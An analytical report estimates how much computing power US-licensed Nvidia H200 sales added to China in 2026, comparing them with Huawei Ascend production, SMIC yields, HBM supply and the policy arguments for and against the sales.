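Huawei's main AI accelerator in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, and the Ascend 950 followed in 2026. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025). SemiAnalysis put the number at 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million in 2026.

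| Estimate of Ascend output | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | At most 200,000 | – |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000–400,000 | – |
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | – |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The estimates for 2025 may differ so much because some count only what Chinese factories could make, while others include chips that Huawei assembled from foreign parts. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024 for a company that was secretly buying them for Huawei. Each 910C needs two dies, so this was enough for almost 1.5 million chips. When the analysis firm TechInsights took a 910C apart, it found TSMC processors and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a December letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025).

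Like Nvidia's stock of H200s, Huawei's stock of parts therefore allowed deliveries to far exceed new production for a while. Kessler's number may have been a fair estimate of how many chips China could make by itself, but it was probably far below the number Huawei's customers received.

### SMIC's wafers and yields

Huawei now depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry, for new processors. US and allied export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC uses an older type and exposes some layers several times to print finer features. This costs more and creates more chances for error. SMIC's best process in volume production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

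SemiAnalysis calls SMIC's yields poor but gives no percentage. An example from Epoch AI shows how much they depend on the size of the die. Suppose that 70% of SMIC's 137 mm² phone processors have no defects. If defects fall at random, the yield is

Y = e^(−AD),

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A 70% yield for the phone processor implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies this rate to Huawei's accelerators.

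| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies in each chip | Two of 665 mm² | Two of 400 mm² |
| Whole dies per wafer | 77 | 137 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Finished chips per wafer | 7 | 24 |
| Computing power per wafer, in H200s | 5 | 12 |

The 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C, which McGuire took as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make advanced chips. Huawei might accept a weaker chip in that situation because, as the table shows, smaller dies give it more than twice as much computing power from each wafer. Real yields could be higher than those in the table, because Huawei can presumably sell chips with some damaged parts switched off.

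Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million 950s in 2026, which would take about 44,000 wafers at 24 chips per wafer. That is less than 2% of the 5-nanometre-family wafers that the world's foundries made in 2025. But SMIC has much less capacity than TSMC, and it also makes phone processors, which earn more per wafer. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first. So wafers were scarce, but officials could move them from one product to another.

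China is also trying to replace foreign equipment. Fortune (2026) cites a July 2026 report in The Information that an unnamed Chinese company had begun making an immersion lithography machine, a type that China mostly buys from the Dutch company ASML. This would make SMIC less exposed to further controls on these older machines, but it wouldn't give SMIC the more advanced kind, which Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce until after 2030.

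### The shortage of HBM

Memory limits Huawei more than wafers do. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, just before US controls on the memory took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei. Each 910C has 128 GB of memory in eight 16 GB stacks, so Huawei's share was enough for about 1.3 million chips before packaging losses.

Huawei designed one version of the 950, the 950PR, to work without ordinary HBM. It probably uses something closer to the memory in phones and laptops, which the Chinese memory maker CXMT can already produce in quantity. The 950DT has faster memory and needs HBM. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 output as follows, with computing power calculated from TPP.

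| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | Computing power, in H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

About 43% of the computing power depends on foreign HBM and only 14% on Chinese HBM, and even that 14% may be optimistic. CXMT aimed to launch its HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had run into production problems, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. Downing (2026) wrote on 25 November in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping memory under its own name without identifying the manufacturer. If none of the 240,000 chips appeared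 in 2026, Huawei's total would fall to the equivalent of about 760,000 H200s.

CXMT's HBM production should grow quickly. SemiAnalysis expects it to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. US controls cover some of the tools for making the vertical connections in a stack, but Chinese buyers can still get most of the machines for bonding the layers together. Even with this growth, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM would support only enough Ascends to match about a million H200s in 2028. The Ascends' weakness would matter more by then, because Nvidia would get nine times as much computing power as they do from each gigabyte of memory.

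In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the launch of its Ascend 960DT by three quarters, to early 2027, and promised yearly upgrades until 2029, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The 960 would be the first Ascend to exceed the H200 in both processing speed and memory bandwidth. An earlier launch doesn't guarantee large volumes, because the new chip will also need HBM.

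### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest known installations of Chinese accelerators. Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or the same number of H200s, in November 2026. It based the estimate on satellite images, cooling equipment, company statements and assumptions about which Ascend chips Huawei installed.

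| Date | Computing power, in H200s | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| February 2028 (forecast) | 141,000 | 351 MW |

Nvidia's licensed H200 sales therefore amounted to slightly more computing power than the whole Horinger site. The H200s would also need less electricity, at 1.25 kilowatts each in an eight-chip server, compared with about 2.1 kilowatts for the same computing power at Horinger. China has plenty of electricity, so Horinger's higher use is a smaller handicap than it would be in the United States.

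Horinger has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, one of the largest American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That makes Colossus 2 equivalent to around 1.2 million H200s, more computing power than all of China's chipmakers are likely to produce in 2026.

### Licences and sales in H200 equivalents

To compare different chips, let nᵢ be the number of chips of type i and Tᵢ the TPP of each. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the total in H200 equivalents is

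E = Σ nᵢTᵢ / 15,832.

AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,920, so it counts as 1.32 H200s. The 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, or 0.51 of an H200. Epoch AI's totals imply that the 910C counts as about 0.79 of an H200.

BIS had approved 579,868 Nvidia chips and 300,000 AMD chips by 11 May. If they were all H200s and MI325Xs, the total is

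579,868 + 300,000 × 1.32 ≈ 976,000.

The House records don't divide the 3.44 million requested chips by maker in the same way. The chips would equal 3.44 million H200s if they were all H200s and 4.55 million if all were MI325Xs. With the same mix as the approvals, they would equal 3.8 million.

Huawei's estimated 2026 output is 880,000. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei produces about 80% of China's AI computing power and that companies such as Cambricon produce the rest, so the national total would be around 1.1 million. The same method puts Huawei's 2025 output at roughly 580,000, if a 910B, its older chip, has half the computing power of a 910C. Huawei's chip output nearly doubled in 2026, but its output of computing power rose by only about half because the 950 is weaker.

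World output is also an estimate. According to Voronoi, Nvidia shipped chips equal to 2.96 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025, which was 65.5% of the total for the five largest designers, so the total was about 4.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that quarterly sales grow about 2.5 times a year, which would bring the 2026 total to 33 million. Dividing Epoch AI's forecast of 23 million for Nvidia by Nvidia's 65.5% share gives 35 million. The table uses 34 million.

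| Quantity | H200 equivalents | Compared with China's 2026 output | Share of world output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by May 2026 | 3.8 million | 3.5 years | 11% |
| Approved by May 2026 | 976,000 | 11 months | 3% |
| Sold by Nvidia by 25 October | 89,000–122,000 | 4–6 weeks | 0.3–0.4% |
| China's output in 2026 | 1.1 million | 1 year | 3% |

Licences generally last four years, so the requests and approvals may not all have led to deliveries in 2026. The world total uses 8-bit speed, by which a B300 equals about 2.5 H200s. A B300 equals 3.8 H200s in TPP, which takes 4-bit work into account. Using TPP throughout would raise the world total and lower every share in the last column.

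China's output is the least certain number. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much computing power as the United States in 2026. The institute put US output at 6.89 million B300 equivalents, so Huawei's would equal 260,000 to 520,000 H200s by TPP. Epoch AI's upper limit for Huawei is higher, at 6% of Nvidia's output, or about 1.4 million H200s. The chips BIS approved would therefore equal between eight months and nearly four years of Huawei's production.

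These totals leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres and the smuggled ones they buy. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found several active routes and warned that its counts were almost certainly too low. The totals also leave out the three million RTX Pro graphics cards that Chinese companies ordered. If each had even a tenth of an H200's TPP, they would add more than twice as much computing power as Nvidia's licensed H200 sales.

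### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures how fast a processor can calculate when it always has data to work on. Real workloads rarely keep it that busy, and the gap between rated and actual speed differs from chip to chip.

One reason is memory bandwidth, which is 4.8 TB/s for an H200, compared with 4 for the 950DT, 3.2 for the 910C and 1.6 for the 950PR. The 950PR is therefore best suited to the first stage of answering a query, when the chip processes the user's text and does a lot of calculation for each piece of data it loads. Writing the answer needs more bandwidth. Measured by bandwidth alone, Huawei's 2026 output would equal about 800,000 H200s, a little below the 880,000 calculated from TPP.

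The 950DT looks much better on this measure. Epoch AI assumes that it costs about $20,000. At that price, it provides slightly more bandwidth per dollar than an H200 at $27,000, but about a third less TPP per dollar. So Huawei's chips can be a sensible purchase for running finished models even when they are a poor one for training.

Huawei may also have an advantage over the H200 in networking. Nvidia's customers usually buy H200s on boards of eight, while Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips through a fast network. According to Bloomberg, White House officials concluded that CloudMatrix performed as well as a Blackwell system with 72 chips. But it uses more than five times as many chips, a serious drawback when chips are scarce. Huawei's next system will link 8,192 chips, though distant chips will share connections that can become congested.

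Software can matter more than any of this. SemiAnalysis ran a model on the same Nvidia system with two different programs, and each chip produced 1,920 units of text per second with one and 9,228 with the other. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

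Reliability is especially important for training, because a job can involve thousands of chips working together for weeks, and one failure can interrupt all of it. McGuire describes Ascends as substantially less reliable than Nvidia's chips, but there are no public failure rates to include in the calculation.

DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, although its TPP is about 79% of the H100's. If every Chinese accelerator fell short of its TPP by the same proportion, China's 2026 output would equal about 840,000 H200s, and Nvidia's licensed sales would equal five to eight weeks of that output. This rough correction is based on one chip and would be wrong for many uses, but it suggests that TPP somewhat understates how much computing power the H200s added.

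### The forecasts of December 2025

When Trump announced the H200 policy, McGuire examined what would happen if Nvidia exported three million H200s to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He concluded that the first year's exports would give China more computing power than it could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split those three million chips equally, each would have 750,000, enough for a single data centre almost three times as large as xAI's Colossus was then.

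John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, warned the Commerce Department about "potentially millions of chips". He also disputed the administration's view of Huawei. Bloomberg had reported that the decision rested partly on an estimate that output of Huawei's 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026.

| Subject | Volume in the forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| H200 exports in 2026 (McGuire) | 3 million | 89,000–122,000 sold by 25 October |
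| Chips China could obtain (House Select Committee on China) | "Potentially millions" | 879,868 approved by May, few of them delivered |
| Huawei's 910C output in 2026 (White House estimate) | "A few million" | About 430,000, by Epoch AI's estimate |

Nvidia's sales were at most 4% of McGuire's figure for 2026. ByteDance and Tencent reportedly received about 10,000 H200s each instead of 750,000.

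McGuire wrote before BIS published its rule, and he was describing a possible policy, not predicting what both governments would allow. The rule soon made his volume impossible, because under its 50% cap, three million exports would have required six million American shipments of the H200. By October 2025, Nvidia had sold only four million H100s and H200s combined outside China, according to a statement by Jensen Huang that Epoch AI cites.

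His comparison with Chinese production has held up better. If Huawei can make only about a million H200s' worth of chips from Chinese HBM in 2028, three million H200s would still be a huge addition. But that comparison doesn't describe the policy's effect in 2026, when the number of chips was much smaller.

The White House estimate has proved inaccurate. Huawei seems to be making fewer than half a million 910Cs, largely from old foreign parts, and replacing them with a weaker chip. If officials expected Huawei to fill China's data centres in 2026 whatever the United States did, they overestimated its production.

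### The case that even limited sales help China

The approvals could add only about a month's worth of domestic output, but critics of the policy argue that H200s relieve the shortage Chinese companies find hardest to solve. *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, says that small shipments ease the strain on leading Chinese firms and buy time for a move to domestic chips. Beijing can stop the imports once it no longer needs them.

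Memory partly supports this argument. Every H200 contains 141 GB of HBM3E, which the United States doesn't allow companies to sell to China separately. The H200s sold by October contained about 13 to 17 million gigabytes. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Huawei 950DTs, with 96 GB of Chinese HBM each, comes to 23 million. So the sales brought in more than half as much HBM as Huawei was expected to get from Chinese factories in the whole year. The 579,868 Nvidia chips approved by May would have brought in about three and a half times Huawei's expected supply.

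The H200s were also meant for training. As Epoch AI argues, Chinese developers will probably prefer Western chips for that work for at least the next few years. A lab that can't train a model reliably on Ascends may gain more from its first 10,000 H200s than the national totals suggest.

One company's allocation of 10,000 chips was still small, at less than 4% of the computing power of xAI's Colossus, which McGuire put at the equivalent of 275,000 H200s in late 2025. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that China as a whole had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, so Nvidia's licensed sales added roughly 5%.

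Military use is harder to assess. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*. At another hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, responded to similar concerns by saying that China already had chips capable of the work. Both could be right, because a military project that needs only a few hundred accelerators can use existing ones, while one that needs tens of thousands would have to compete for them with companies such as ByteDance.

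### The case that sales keep China dependent

Supporters of the sales want Chinese companies to keep building on American technology. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, welcomed the H200 decision because it would help the United States "continue to be the standard". Huang has called a shift to Huawei chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

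The argument is strongest for software. When developers use Ascends for demanding work, they find faults that Huawei can fix, and the fixes make the chips more attractive to the next developer. Nvidia built much of its lead this way. If Chinese labs can buy enough H200s, they have less reason to put up with Huawei's software and help improve it.

The argument that imports would take sales away from Huawei is less convincing. Kessler said in 2025 that Huawei couldn't make enough Ascends to meet demand. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs, but that the timing depends on how many Huawei can produce. A company in that position can sell every chip it makes whether or not its customers also buy H200s. Chinese chipmakers don't seem to be short of money either, since they can draw on state support and large domestic capital markets.

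In 2026, H200s sold to China mostly added to the country's computing power and displaced few domestic chips. That could change if Chinese production catches up with demand. Imports might then force Huawei to cut its prices or leave factories partly idle.

Supporters also point out that the policy withheld Nvidia's better chips. Kratsios called the H200 a "suboptimal chip" and stressed that Blackwells and Rubins would stay off limits. Withholding them makes the sales less dangerous to American interests, but it also gives Chinese developers less reason to stay with Nvidia once Huawei has a chip as good as the H200.

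### What Beijing's refusal implies

If China badly needed H200s, its government had a clear reason to let them in. McGuire explained its earlier refusal of the H20 as "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. But when Beijing was offered the much better H200, it refused that too, at least until July. It may have been holding out for Blackwells, but the simpler explanation is that it was willing to give up some computing power to protect its own chipmakers.

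McGuire also suggested that Beijing might not realise how little its factories could produce. Huawei had reason to encourage confidence. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* relays a claim from August 2025 that domestic chipmakers had largely overcome US limits on computing power. But the decision to allow some H200s for training suggests that officials understood the shortage, or learned of it from companies that couldn't get enough chips.

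Because Beijing kept most of the licensed chips out, the sales added some computing power to China, but much less than critics had feared. This outcome is poor evidence that the American rule was safe. If Chinese customs officials had chosen differently, the same licences could have let in chips equivalent to nearly a year of China's own output.

The refusal is a bigger problem for the argument about dependence. It suggests that Beijing shares the American view that imports could hold back Chinese chipmakers. Wei Shaojun, a vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, urged companies to be cautious about ordering H200s and questioned Washington's "true strategic intent". But a government that sees this risk can limit it, as Beijing did by admitting few chips and steering companies towards domestic chips for running their models.

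Huawei has benefited from that choice. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). In June, Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026), in the South China Morning Post, reported that the two companies were set to dominate the country's AI server market. Nvidia is unlikely to remain the standard in China while it sells so little there.

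Training is the main exception. DeepSeek intends to use its 160,000 Ascends to run models and has no current plans to train on them, so Chinese labs may stay dependent on Nvidia for training even as they move most other work to domestic chips. Nvidia's halt in November will test that dependence, because labs that want more computing power for training will have to make better use of the chips they already own, find Nvidia chips elsewhere or try Huawei's again.
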